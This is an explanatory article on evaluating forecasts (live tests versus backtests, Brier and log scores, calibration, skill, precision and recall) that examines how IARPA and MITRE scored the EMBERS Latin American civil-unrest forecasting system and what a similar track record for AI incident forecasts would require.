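# Live, independently scored forecasts and retrospective backtests: EMBERS and what a track record for AI incident forecasts would require

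## Live forecasts, backtests and how forecasts are scored

EMBERS was an automated system that forecast protests, strikes and other civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. It began in November 2012 with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes an unusually strict test. The system emailed each forecast to IARPA as soon as the forecast was produced, and a separate organisation, MITRE, compiled the list of protests that had happened.

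Forecasts about AI incidents rarely face a test like that. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases ranging from deepfake scams to robotaxi crashes, treats an AI incident as a real-world harm or near harm caused by the deployment of an AI system. Anyone can assign a probability to the next incident, but it is much harder to find out whether such probabilities are any good. Most of the difficulty involves a few ideas that weather and earthquake forecasters worked out long ago.

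### One question, asked twice

Suppose that on 31 January 2027 a forecaster writes down a 90% probability that the AI Incident Database will add more than 100 new incidents between 1 February and 30 April, and emails it to someone who will keep it. The database numbers its incidents as it adds them, so they are easy to count. The 90% is a live forecast (many fields say "prospective"), which means the forecaster fixed it and sent it to someone else before anybody knew the outcome. Its issue date is 31 January, the day it was delivered, after which the forecaster can no longer change it.

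A forecast of 90% might start from the base rate, which is how often this kind of event has happened in the past. *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly review on the database's site, gives incident numbers 1153 through 1253 for August to October 2025, a total of 101 incidents (Atherton, 2025). Atherton's February 2026 roundup has 108 for the next three months, and the May and August roundups have 109 and 148. The count therefore passed 100 in all four quarters. Four observations are too few to justify a forecast of 100%, and a correction that goes back to Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 5/6, or 83%.

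A forecast of 83% made in this way, without any reasoning about AI, is a baseline, a simple forecast that a system must beat to show skill. This baseline is probably too low, because the numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, 210 more than at the end of July. That increase also makes a question with a threshold of 100 rather uninformative.

A backtest applies a forecasting method to events whose outcomes are already known, as if the forecast were being made on a past date. For example, a researcher in December 2026 might want to know what a method would have forecast on 30 April 2026 for the following three months. The researcher would give the method only material from before May, ask whether the count will pass 100, and compare the forecast with the actual count of 148.

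The method should have no access to that answer, although information from after the supposed forecast date often reaches it, a fault known as leakage. But the researcher has seen the answer and also chose the question. The three earlier counts were 101, 108 and 109, so a crude rule that expects more of the same would correctly predict a count above 100 but wrongly predict one below 120. Either threshold would have been sensible in April. A researcher who chooses between them knowing that the count was 148 is also choosing the result, perhaps without noticing.

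A live forecaster cannot change a forecast after its issue date, but a researcher who gets a poor score in a backtest can adjust the method, try another quarter, move the threshold and run the test again. Readers may see only the last run. Earthquake scientists have worried about this for years. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) warns that a good result on past data may show only that a model fits the data used to calibrate it. Live testing "effectively eliminates concerns about overfitting" (tuning a method to the accidents of one set of data), according to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013). The April 2026 exercise was what *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) calls a "pseudo-prospective" test, in which modellers calibrate on data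 up to a certain time and then forecast the period after it.

Backtests are useful mainly because live tests are slow. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call live testing the gold standard but say it can take months or years. That is too slow for a developer who wants to compare two versions of a system this week. The live question above takes three months to produce a single outcome.

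### Saying what would count

Both versions of the question depend on resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the forecast event has happened. "Will add more than 100 incidents" could refer to entries that the database adds during the window or to events that occur during it. The two counts can be very different. Atherton points out that entries always follow the events, with a lag that varies a great deal. One entry from the batch of May to July 2026 concerns an arrest in June 2021. The same batch has a cluster of cases from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Some events from late July missed the cutoff and went into the next batch.

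So a forecaster who estimates how often AI goes wrong could lose to one who considers how the editor spends his time. That is fair if the question is about entries, but the criteria need to say so. They should also name the page used to resolve the question and the date on which it will be read, because the record can change after the forecast is issued. The roundup for August to October 2025 was published on 8 November 2025, and its page was updated in March 2026. With a count of 101, withdrawing a single entry would have changed the answer from yes to no.

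### Scoring a probability

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. Most forecasts are scored with one of two rules. In both, p is the probability given to the event, and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is (p − y)², so it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer.

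The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Its best value is also 0, but it has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, although some authors drop the minus sign from the logarithmic score, which makes higher scores better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, two well-known public forecasting sites, use the Brier score and the logarithmic score respectively.

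Now take two forecasters who consider whether some serious kind of AI incident will happen within a year. The first says 2% and the second says 10%. In ordinary speech they agree that it probably won't. Their scores look like this:

| | Brier, 2% | Brier, 10% | Logarithmic, 2% | Logarithmic, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.9604 | 0.8100 | 3.912 | 2.303 |
| It does not happen | 0.0004 | 0.0100 | 0.020 | 0.105 |

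Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and another gives it 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.0096. If it does, the second's is better by 0.1504, and the first needs about sixteen similar questions without an event to make up the difference. A single outcome therefore tells us little about who was right, because most of the time the lower forecast scores better even when the higher one is closer to the true probability.

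Over many such questions, the 10% forecaster gets the better Brier score if the events happen more than 6% of the time, and the better logarithmic score if they happen more than about 5% of the time. If the true frequency lies between these thresholds, the two rules rank the forecasters in opposite orders. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that, in general, scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is, so the people who run a test need to choose the rule before they see the results. The choice matters most at very low probabilities, where *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that the two rules treat errors quite differently.

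### What makes a rule proper

Both rules are proper, unlike many plausible alternatives. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives them a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

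Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is p and states q. Their expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest, at zero, when q equals p, so the forecaster gets the lowest (best) expected score by stating p.

A rule that penalizes the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome rewards forecasters for understating the chance of unlikely events, though it looks just as reasonable. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% and says so expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. Saying 0% instead lowers the expected penalty to 0.10. Anyone who thinks an event is unlikely therefore does best by calling it impossible, which is an especially harmful incentive for people who forecast rare disasters.

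Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%, has a milder version of the problem. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes it as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. Forecasts of 2%, 10% and 49% all get the same score. If an event happens in only 2% of cases, a forecaster can reach 98% accuracy by saying "no" every time.

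### Calibration, precision and recall

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events given 10% should happen. Calibration is desirable, but it is a poor goal by itself. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which one is more likely to be chosen. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster looks badly calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but the forecast is clearly more useful. The second forecaster also has the better average Brier score, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first (lower is better).

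Some systems, including EMBERS, issue warnings without fixing in advance which events they will cover. Each EMBERS warning named a kind of protest, a place and a date, and gave a probability. To judge such a system, someone has to match its warnings to real events. Precision is the share of warnings that match a real event, and recall is the share of real events that some warning matched. If a system issues 40 warnings about AI incidents, 30 of them match, and the record for the period holds 60 incidents, then precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.5. It is easy to raise either figure at the expense of the other. A system that warns of everything will miss nothing, and one that issues a single safe warning a year can have perfect precision. Precision and recall also ignore the probabilities attached to the warnings, so they can't replace a proper score.

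### Skill

No knowledge was needed to get a seemingly excellent Brier score of 0.0099 in the conclave, because the score depends heavily on how rare the events are. Someone who always states the correct base rate b can expect a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time.

Paleka and colleagues consider a set of fifty coin flips and fifty questions about events with a base rate of 5%, scored by average Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips averages 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1 and gets the better score. For AI incidents, this ranking is the reverse of what is needed, because people most want to hear about the rare events.

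The usual remedy is to measure skill, meaning improvement over a baseline. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) defines a skill score as the gain over a reference forecast divided by the gain that a perfect forecast would have achieved. For the Brier score, this is 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score). If the baseline always forecasts the base rate b, its score is b(1 − b), which is the form *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses for weather. A skill of zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means the forecaster did worse. The second conclave forecaster has a skill of about 0.14.

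Wheatcroft, however, makes three criticisms of the ratio. One is that it is biased in small samples, which matters for any test with few events. In his simplest case, which uses squared errors of numerical forecasts, two systems are equally good by construction, so the average skill score should be zero. With N forecasts it is instead 1 − N/(N − 2), or −0.25 for ten forecasts. The difference between the two scores does not have this bias. It is less tidy to report, but it seems safer for AI incidents.

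### Live, independent, published

Publishing a forecast, making it before the event and having somebody check it are three virtues, though people often treat them as one. A forecast can have any one of them without the others.

A company's safety team might email a forecast to a colleague and then score it themselves at the end of the quarter. That forecast is live, but it is neither independently scored nor public. The scoring is the weak point, because the team decides whether a borderline case counts.

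Independent scoring doesn't require a live forecast. In 2009, modellers submitted eighteen five-year earthquake forecasts for Italy to a testing centre at ETH Zurich for a live experiment. Such a centre can also check the same forecasts before the five years are up by scoring them against old earthquake catalogues. The modellers then aren't scoring their own forecasts, but they may have known about those earthquakes when they built the models.

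A research team can publish a backtest that it designed, ran and scored itself. Publication helps critics find mistakes, but the outcomes were still already known when the team ran the test.

Publication protects against a kind of cheating that the other two can miss. A forecaster who sends twenty different sealed forecasts to twenty people can later produce only the one that came true. A public list of all the forecasts prevents this, and so does a single recipient who keeps everything. But a public warning about a particular kind of misuse may change what companies, criminals or the editors of a database do next, a problem that barely arises with earthquakes.

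EMBERS forecasts were live and independently scored. They did not need to be posted publicly, because the sponsor held the emails. Protests were also a helpful subject to forecast. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say they chose Latin America because protests happen there every day and the news media cover them well. Serious AI incidents are much scarcer, and people disagree about which cases count, so it is unclear whether the design IARPA used for protests would work for them.

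## How EMBERS forecasts were issued and scored

IARPA worked out most of the scoring rules before anyone had built EMBERS. In August 2011 the agency briefed researchers on a new programme, Open Source Indicators, which would pay teams to forecast political crises, disease outbreaks and similar upheavals from public ("open source") data such as news, tweets and web searches. In *Open Source Indicators (OSI) Proposers’ Day Briefing*, the programme's manager, Matheny (2011), explained that the teams would choose their own data and methods, while a government team would decide what had happened and score the forecasts. IARPA's call for proposals, *Open Source Indicators (OSI) Program* (2011), followed later that month and stated that the programme aimed to "beat the news".

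At the start, the government team would give the teams a list of significant events in Latin America over the previous year. It would then supply a monthly list of the events for which it would have expected a warning. Teams would begin sending warnings in the fifth month, but their scores would count towards the programme's targets only from the ninth. IARPA wanted an average lead time of seven days, with precision and recall of 0.80 each, by the end of the third year.

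Matheny also ruled out any "human in the loop". Experts on the region could help build and train a system, but they couldn't guide it while it ran or remove its implausible warnings before IARPA saw them. The score would therefore measure the system alone. Every warning also needed an audit trail, a record of the evidence behind it and the weight given to each piece.

IARPA selected the evaluator in November 2011, before the forecasters started work, according to Reed's *Open Source Indicators Project*. It chose MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government. The programme began in April 2012 with three competing teams, from BBN, HRL and Virginia Tech, and formal evaluation ended in March 2015. EMBERS was the Virginia Tech entry, and its contract was worth more than $15 million, according to the university's flyer *EMBERS*.

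### From tweets to an alert

EMBERS collected between 200 and 2,000 messages a second from Twitter, news sites, blogs and many other sources. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe how the software then identified the dates and places each message referred to. If someone tweeted on 14 January 2013 that a union would meet "mañana" (tomorrow), the software changed the word to 15 January. Places were harder to identify, because only about 5% of tweets carried coordinates, and the people who sent those tweets tended to be richer, since they owned smartphones. The software therefore also used people's profiles and any place names in the text. A news article might mention the site of a protest, the reporter's location and the newspaper's home town, and the software had to infer which place the article was mainly about.

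Five models used this material, and each produced its own forecasts:

- The planned-protest model looked for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It also read Facebook event pages, and it ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets.
- The volume-based model was a regression that estimated the chance of unrest in a country. Its inputs included daily counts of protest words in tweets and news, exchange rates, use of the anonymity network Tor and two databases of political events.
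- Dynamic query expansion began with a few words such as "protest" and "march", found tweets that used them, added the most distinctive words in those tweets to its search, and repeated this until the list settled. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, report that in Venezuela it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper, which nobody would have thought to put on a fixed list of protest words.
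- The cascades model tracked how topics spread from one Twitter user to another. It used the size and duration of the spread to estimate the chance of a protest on the same topic the next day.
- The baseline model ignored current events altogether. If MITRE's recent lists showed the same kind of protest, by the same kind of people, in the same place and on the same day of the week, at least twice in three months, the model forecast another one two weeks ahead.

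Some EMBERS forecasts were thus base-rate forecasts by design.

A final stage, which the team called fusion and suppression, combined these forecasts into a single stream of alerts. The software discarded exact duplicates. If two alerts differed only in the predicted date, by two days or less, it treated the second as an update to the first. Some models couldn't predict every detail, so the software filled the gaps with details common in MITRE's past lists. If a model predicted an improbable city, the software could replace it with a more likely one nearby. It also estimated how well each alert would score and suppressed those with low estimates.

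All of this is legitimate, because the alerts still went out before anyone could score them. But when an alert named a city, a group and a grievance, the model may have predicted only one of the three, with the other two filled in from base rates.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues give an example of an alert. On 27 December 2013, EMBERS forecast that an ethnic group would protest about energy and resources in Quito, Ecuador, on 4 January 2014, and gave a probability of 0.87. Each alert covered when, where, who, why and how likely, and the "why" included whether the protest would be violent. EMBERS automatically emailed about 40 alerts a day, and the delivery date counted as the forecast's issue date.

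The team archived all the data that passed through the system, so an analyst could trace any alert back to the messages and models behind it. Muthiah and colleagues reproduce a summary of an alert for a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014. Its audit trail includes an article from 17 February, and the summary mentions a march planned for the 18th, so this forecast seems to have relied at least partly on the previous day's news. The summary also gives 16 December 2014, ten months after the alert, as the date on which President Maduro accused an official of something, presumably because the software had misread a date. Without the trail, it would be hard to catch such errors or to tell whether the system had deduced that an event was likely or had found an announcement of it.

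### MITRE's list of protests

The event record for EMBERS was the Gold Standard Report, a monthly list of protests that MITRE's analysts compiled from newspapers. Saraf and Ramakrishnan's *EMBERS AutoGSR*, which describes software they built to automate the job, reports that the manual work took 10 to 15 analysts working 20 hours a week each, plus two quality-control analysts and a manager, for a total of 258 to 358 hours a week. They searched for articles, skimmed them, read the promising ones and recorded each protest in the same format as an alert, adding the date a newspaper reported it.

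Most articles that contain a protest word aren't about protests. Saraf and Ramakrishnan put the ratio at roughly one relevant article to eight irrelevant ones. For example, "tomar protesta" means to swear in a public official, and sports reporters often write about attacks.

The analysts also needed a definition of civil unrest to decide which events to include. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define it as people protesting against the government or another large organisation about specific policies, issues or situations. A gang that stops buses to extort money from their owners doesn't count, but a protest about the government's failure to control the gang does. Analysts could therefore refer to a written definition when they disagreed about a borderline case, although the definition is broad enough to leave much to their judgement.

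The choice of newspapers also mattered. In Brazil, MITRE used the electronic edition of a print newspaper owned by the media group Globo. Saraf and Ramakrishnan's software accidentally included Globo's real-time news portal too, and counted successive stories about one developing event as separate protests. In December 2015, the software found 99% of the Brazilian protests on MITRE's list, but only 21% of the protests it recorded were on that list. Switching from one of these websites to the other for evaluation could greatly change a forecaster's precision and recall.

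Ramakrishnan and his co-authors did not help compile MITRE's list. They did train their models on it, but this is harmless in a live test because each list covers only the past. The automated list is more worrying because Saraf and Ramakrishnan, who worked at Virginia Tech, intended their software to help evaluate EMBERS as well as retrain it. Even if a record built by the forecaster's own colleagues is accurate, an evaluation based on it is less independent than one based on MITRE's manual work.

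### The four dates

An evaluator uses four dates to compare an alert with a protest. The Quito alert was made on 27 December (the forecast date) and predicted a protest on 4 January (the predicted event date). The protest happened on 2 January (the event date) and was reported on 5 January (the reported date). The alert qualified because its forecast date came before the reported date, and the nine days between them were its lead time.

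That rule doesn't use the event date, so an alert could go out after a protest and still count as having predicted it. If EMBERS had sent the Quito alert on 4 January, two days after the protest, the lead time would have been one day. The alert could also have given 2 January as its predicted date and received full marks for accuracy.

IARPA deliberately measured lead time to the earliest report of an event, which Matheny specified was "not necessarily time of event". He illustrated this with an imaginary flu outbreak in the Brazilian city of Curitiba that happens on 3 November 2011 and is reported on 11 November. A team sends warnings on 3, 5 and 9 November, each more specific than the last. The first gets a quality score of 3.33. The third gets a perfect 4 and a lead time of two days, even though it arrives six days after the outbreak.

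The programme's stated purpose was to "anticipate and/or detect" disruptions, and health officials would surely like to hear of an outbreak before it reaches the newspapers. But detection is a different skill from forecasting, and the EMBERS lead time mixes the two:

lead time = (event date − forecast date) + (reported date − event date)

The first bracket is advance notice and the second is reporting delay. For the Quito alert, they were six days and three days. The delay is probably short for most protests, because newspapers cover them quickly. But AI incidents can take years to reach a database, so the delay could account for nearly all of their lead time. A test of forecasting alone would require the forecast to be dated before the event.

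### A quality score out of four

The evaluator scored an alert against a protest only if both concerned the same country, the forecast date preceded the reported date, and the predicted and actual event dates were within seven days of each other. A stricter version also required the two locations to be within 300 km of each other.

Each pair that passed received a quality score, which was the sum of four scores between 0 and 1.

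The date score was 1 − min(d, 7)/7, where d is the number of days between the predicted and actual event dates. Each day of error, up to seven, lowered the score by one seventh of a point.

The location score was ⅓l₁ + ⅓l₁l₂ + ⅓l₁l₂l₃, where l₁, l₂ and l₃ are 1 if the alert had the right country, state and city respectively, and 0 if not. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct city name added nothing to the score if the state was wrong, which makes sense when several towns share a name. An alternative formula, 0.33 + 0.66(1 − min(k, 300)/300), used the distance k in kilometres between the predicted and actual cities, and gave more credit to near misses across a state border.

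The event-type score had the same three steps as the location score. An alert earned a third of a point for forecasting civil unrest, another third for the right reason for the protest, and the last third for correctly predicting whether it would be violent. The population score was 1 for the right group and 0 for the wrong one.

Suppose EMBERS issues an alert on 3 March for a protest on 10 March. The protest happens on 12 March in another city in the same state, and a newspaper reports it on 13 March. The alert correctly predicted the reason for the protest and the group involved, but was wrong about whether it would be violent.

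| Part of the alert | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Two days out | 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 |
| Location | Right country and state, wrong city | 0.67 |
| Event type | Right reason, wrong about violence | 0.67 |
| Population | Right group | 1.00 |
| Total | | 3.05 |

The lead time is ten days, of which nine are advance notice.

An alert can score 3.05 out of 4 even if it would have sent the police to the wrong city on the wrong day with the wrong equipment. Any pair that passes the checks gets at least 0.67, a third of a point for naming the country and another third for forecasting some kind of unrest, and both take little insight in a region with daily protests. In late 2013, a simple model based on protest rates over the previous three months averaged about 2.5, which makes 2.5 a better baseline than zero for judging a score of 3.05.

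Partial credit does help developers tell whether they are making progress. If only perfect alerts counted, a system that usually got the state right but the city wrong would look no better than one that guessed at random.

Sending an alert earlier also does not raise its score. If EMBERS had sent the alert on 12 March, the day of the protest, and named that day, the date score would rise to 1 and the total to 3.33, but the lead time would fall from ten days to one. IARPA measured quality and lead time separately, so a reader needs both to tell a vague early alert from a precise late one.

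The scoring formulas varied between documents. Matheny's original plan allowed a date error of up to 30 days, so a two-day error would have lowered the score by 0.07 instead of 0.29. Muthiah and colleagues score an alert that predicted a protest about wages in Curitiba; the actual protest was about housing in Matinhos, 84.5 km away. They give the alert a third of a point for correctly predicting no violence, although it gave the wrong reason for the protest, and they use a distance formula without the 0.33 minimum, for a total of 3.09. Under the 2014 paper's rules, with the distance formula, the same alert would get about 2.85. The difference is about half the gap between 2.5 and 3.05, so comparing average scores from different years would be unwise without checking that the formula stayed the same.

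### Which alert goes with which protest

EMBERS sent well over a thousand alerts in a typical month, and MITRE's list had hundreds of protests. The list didn't exist yet when the alerts were sent, so somebody had to match alerts to protests afterwards.

Maximum-weight bipartite matching paired alerts with protests. Each eligible pair had a quality score, and an algorithm chose the set of pairs with the highest total score, using each alert and each protest at most once. The matching was done every month, and alerts left over from the previous month could be matched as well.

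Each protest can be matched to only one alert, so fifty alerts can't all be credited with predicting the same march. Precision and recall are then calculated from the number of matched pairs. But the algorithm chooses the matches that give the highest total score, so when it is unclear which protest an alert referred to, the scoring favors the forecaster.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues discuss the objection that this matching can ignore the order of events. Suppose EMBERS issues two alerts for São Paulo, one for a workers' protest about wages on 10 June and one for a teachers' protest about government policy on 12 June. The teachers protest on 11 June and the workers on 13 June, and all the other details are right. Ordinary matching pairs the alerts with the protests by subject, scoring 3.57 for the workers' pair and 3.86 for the teachers' pair. The alert for the earlier date is then paired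 with the later protest, so lines connecting the pairs would cross if the alerts and protests were each listed by date.

Non-crossing matching does not allow this pairing. It must match the wages alert with the teachers and the policy alert with the workers, and each pair scores only 2.19 because the reason and the group are wrong. Here the ordinary method gives the more sensible answer. Non-crossing matching seems more useful as a check on whether a good result depends on generous pairing. EMBERS had fewer matches and lower quality under the non-crossing rule, but still did better than base rates.

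### The probability score

The last measure scored the probability attached to each alert as 1 − (o − p)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the alert found a match and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score subtracted from 1, so higher is better. The Quito alert had a probability of 0.87, so it would score 0.98 with a match and 0.24 without one. The programme averaged this score over all alerts, but averaged quality and lead time only over those with a match.

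In Matheny's plan, o recorded whether the event had happened within 30 days. In the EMBERS version, it recorded whether the matching algorithm had paired the alert with an event. An alert with the wrong city, reason and group, and a date six days off, could still be matched and count as a success. Conversely, if two alerts described the same march, only one could be matched to it. If no other protest was available, the second alert counted as a failure even though the march took place as predicted. A well-calibrated 0.87 therefore meant an 87% chance of a match, which depended partly on the other alerts EMBERS had sent that month.

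A system that decides which alerts to send, as EMBERS did, could also raise its average score by withholding uncertain alerts or adding many improbable ones. The Brier score is proper, so it rewards an honest probability for any given alert, but the expected score still depends on that probability. An alert with an honest probability p has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 at 50%, 0.91 at 90% and 0.99 at 1%.

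### What a flood of alerts would earn

With the second tactic, a forecaster can earn a lot of credit without foreseeing much. Saraf and Ramakrishnan list six categories of reason for a protest and eleven population groups. With two options for violence, that makes 132 possible descriptions of a protest in a given city on a given day.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that some city has a protest almost every Saturday. Two weeks before the next one, the forecaster sends all 132 possible alerts for it, each with a probability of 1/132. One protest takes place, and a newspaper reports it on Sunday. The algorithm matches the protest to the one alert that is right in every detail.

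| Measure | IARPA's third-year target | 132 alerts, one protest |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Lead time | 7 days | 15 days |
| Probability score | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.008 |

The forecaster easily beats four of the five targets, and only its precision reveals its weakness. IARPA was right to require all five, and quoting such a system's quality score or recall without its precision omits the most important number.

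Precision is less of a safeguard where events are common. If protests in a country occur at random, once every five days on average, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will fall within a week of any date a forecaster picks. The lenient rules would therefore match nearly all of a small set of arbitrarily dated alerts to events, and their precision would be high. Their quality scores would be mediocre, but the only way to know what counts as mediocre is to score uninformed alerts using the same matching rules. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did this with their base-rate model, which provides a baseline for interpreting their quality scores that the four-point scale alone does not.

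## What four years of EMBERS forecasts showed

EMBERS met most of IARPA's targets but never met the one for quality. Muthiah and colleagues report its results after one, two and three years of the programme. The targets are in brackets.

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 3.89 (1) | 7.54 (3) | 9.76 (7) |
| Probability score | 0.72 (0.60) | 0.89 (0.70) | 0.88 (0.85) |
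| Quality score | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |
| Recall | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |
| Precision | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |

Apart from quality, the only target EMBERS missed was recall at month 36, which fell short by 0.01. According to Muthiah and colleagues, lead time was the easiest target because organisers sometimes announce a protest several weeks ahead. Quality was the hardest because it is the sum of four scores, so improving one of them, such as the date score, raised the total only a little.

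Some of the changes in the table may reflect how strict the team made the last stage of EMBERS, a filter that suppressed weak alerts. A stricter filter raises precision and lowers recall. It also raises quality, because the programme averaged quality only over alerts that had a match. Ramakrishnan and colleagues showed that the filter could move the most common quality score from about 2.25 to about 3.2. The second year looks a lot like stricter filtering, since precision and quality rose while recall fell. The third year is more impressive, because recall and quality both rose and precision fell only slightly.

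The probability scores are weaker than they look, because by the second year a forecaster could have done about as well or better by assigning a probability of 100% to every EMBERS alert. Each alert would then score 1 if it found a match and 0 if it didn't, so the average would equal the precision. At month 24 that gives 0.94, which is better than the 0.89 EMBERS achieved. At month 36 it gives 0.87, almost the same as EMBERS and enough to meet the target. The probabilities did contain some information, since Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that alerts with higher probabilities matched more often.

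Precision and recall also have a problem, which is visible in the 2014 results for individual countries. Recall was 1.0 in Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, and precision was 1.0 in Paraguay. So in seven of the ten countries, either every protest was matched to an alert or every alert was matched to a protest. Brazil's precision was 0.45, so EMBERS sent more than two alerts there for each protest on MITRE's list. If the shorter of the two lists, alerts or protests, always matches completely, precision and recall depend mostly on how many alerts the system sends. Evidence of skill then has to come from the quality scores and from comparing them with the scores a less informed system would get.

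### Comparisons with base rates

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a base-rate model built from the previous three months of protests. EMBERS's quality score was higher by about 0.4 under the lenient matching rules and by about 1.0 under the strict rules, which set a 300 km limit. The gap probably widened because a model based only on past rates often predicts protests in the wrong part of a country, which the lenient rules don't penalize. The comparison is some of the best evidence in their paper, but they say they lacked the space to describe it in detail.

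The advantage also varied by month. It was nearly 0.5 in months of upheaval such as June 2013, but in quieter months such as November 2013 the base-rate model did about as well as EMBERS. Muthiah and colleagues also report that EMBERS made almost twice as many perfect forecasts (those scoring 4.0) as the base-rate model in 2013. But a system that sends more alerts has more chances of a perfect match, so the share of alerts that were perfect would be a better comparison.

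EMBERS also contained a history-only model of its own, the baseline model. For one month, Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the average quality of each model across all the countries it covered:

| Model | Quality score |
|---|---|
| Baseline (history only) | 3.0 |
| Cascades (Argentina and Venezuela only) | 3.0 |
| Dynamic query expansion | 2.97 |
| Volume-based | 2.88 |
| Planned protest | 2.76 |
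| EMBERS as a whole | 3.11 |

The history-only model matched or beat every model that used tweets and news. It had the highest score in five of the ten countries, and the whole system scored only 0.11 higher.

The rest of EMBERS may still have been useful. The baseline model forecast only combinations of place, group, grievance and weekday that had occurred at least twice in three months, and about two thirds of the combinations on the list occurred once. It therefore forecast only the protests that were easiest to predict, and an average over matched alerts leaves out the protests it didn't forecast. Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that combining the models was necessary for high recall, which is plausible, but the size of the advantage depends on the choice of baseline. A fairer test would give a history-only system the same filter as EMBERS and let it send the same number of alerts.

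### What news and social media added

Muthiah and colleagues also tested how much EMBERS depended on its sources by removing some of them and comparing the results with those of the full system:

| Sources removed | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Social media | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

Without social media, EMBERS did better on every measure except recall, which fell by a third. Tweets and Facebook pages seem to have revealed many protests that the other sources missed, but also to have added a lot of noise. News and blogs supplied more of the advance warning, presumably because they carried calls to protest. Muthiah and colleagues conclude that a good system needs both social media and news and blogs.

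However, the precision figures don't fit the system IARPA scored. A 79% rise would take even the lowest precision in the programme results, 0.59, to 1.06, and precision can't exceed 1. The test must have used a different period or filter setting, so its percentages may not apply to the main results.

*Multi-Source Models for Civil Unrest Forecasting* describes a similar test using logistic regression models, scored against MITRE's list. News and social media were more informative than the other sources, which included exchange rates and two databases of political events.

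### Surprising protests

Muthiah and colleagues calculated recall separately for the surprising events on MITRE's list, because average scores can hide whether a system predicts the protests that people most want to hear about.

They treated the list as a cube of counts whose three dimensions were country, protesting group and type of protest. One cell might count the protests by Mexican teachers about government policy. For each month, they filled the cube with the previous three months' protests and estimated how many each cell would contain if nothing unusual were happening.

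The estimate started with a 1 in every cell. An algorithm then rescaled the cells repeatedly until they added up to the observed total for each pair of features, such as all protests by Mexican teachers, or all Mexican protests about government policy. The result is called a maximum-entropy estimate because it assumes as little as possible beyond those totals. The team then scaled the estimates to the total number of protests in the current month and flagged any cell whose actual count differed from the estimate by more than five standard deviations. If the estimate for a cell was 4 protests, with a standard deviation of 2, the team would flag it as unusually busy only if it had at least 15 protests.

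The method detects changes in the mix of protests, such as a sudden concentration in one country and group. Because of the final scaling, a month in which every kind of protest doubled would contain no surprises.

Muthiah and colleagues list 13 surprising surges in protest between May 2013 and October 2014, each covering one country in one month. They report that EMBERS forecast these surges consistently and the base-rate model did not. This is encouraging, because a system that only repeats the past should miss them. But the 13 cases come from only nine separate waves of protest, since four waves, including Brazil's in 2013 and Venezuela's in 2014, account for two cases each.

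The test also measures only recall, and only in months that turned out to be surprising. A system that often predicted upheaval would do well, because its false alarms in other months wouldn't count. EMBERS did sometimes predict too many protests. It forecast the start of a Colombian truckers' strike in February 2015 but overestimated the number of protests on the 11th and 12th.

A month is also long enough for a system to miss the start of a wave and catch up later. EMBERS did this in Brazil in June 2013, one of the 13 cases.

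### What EMBERS missed

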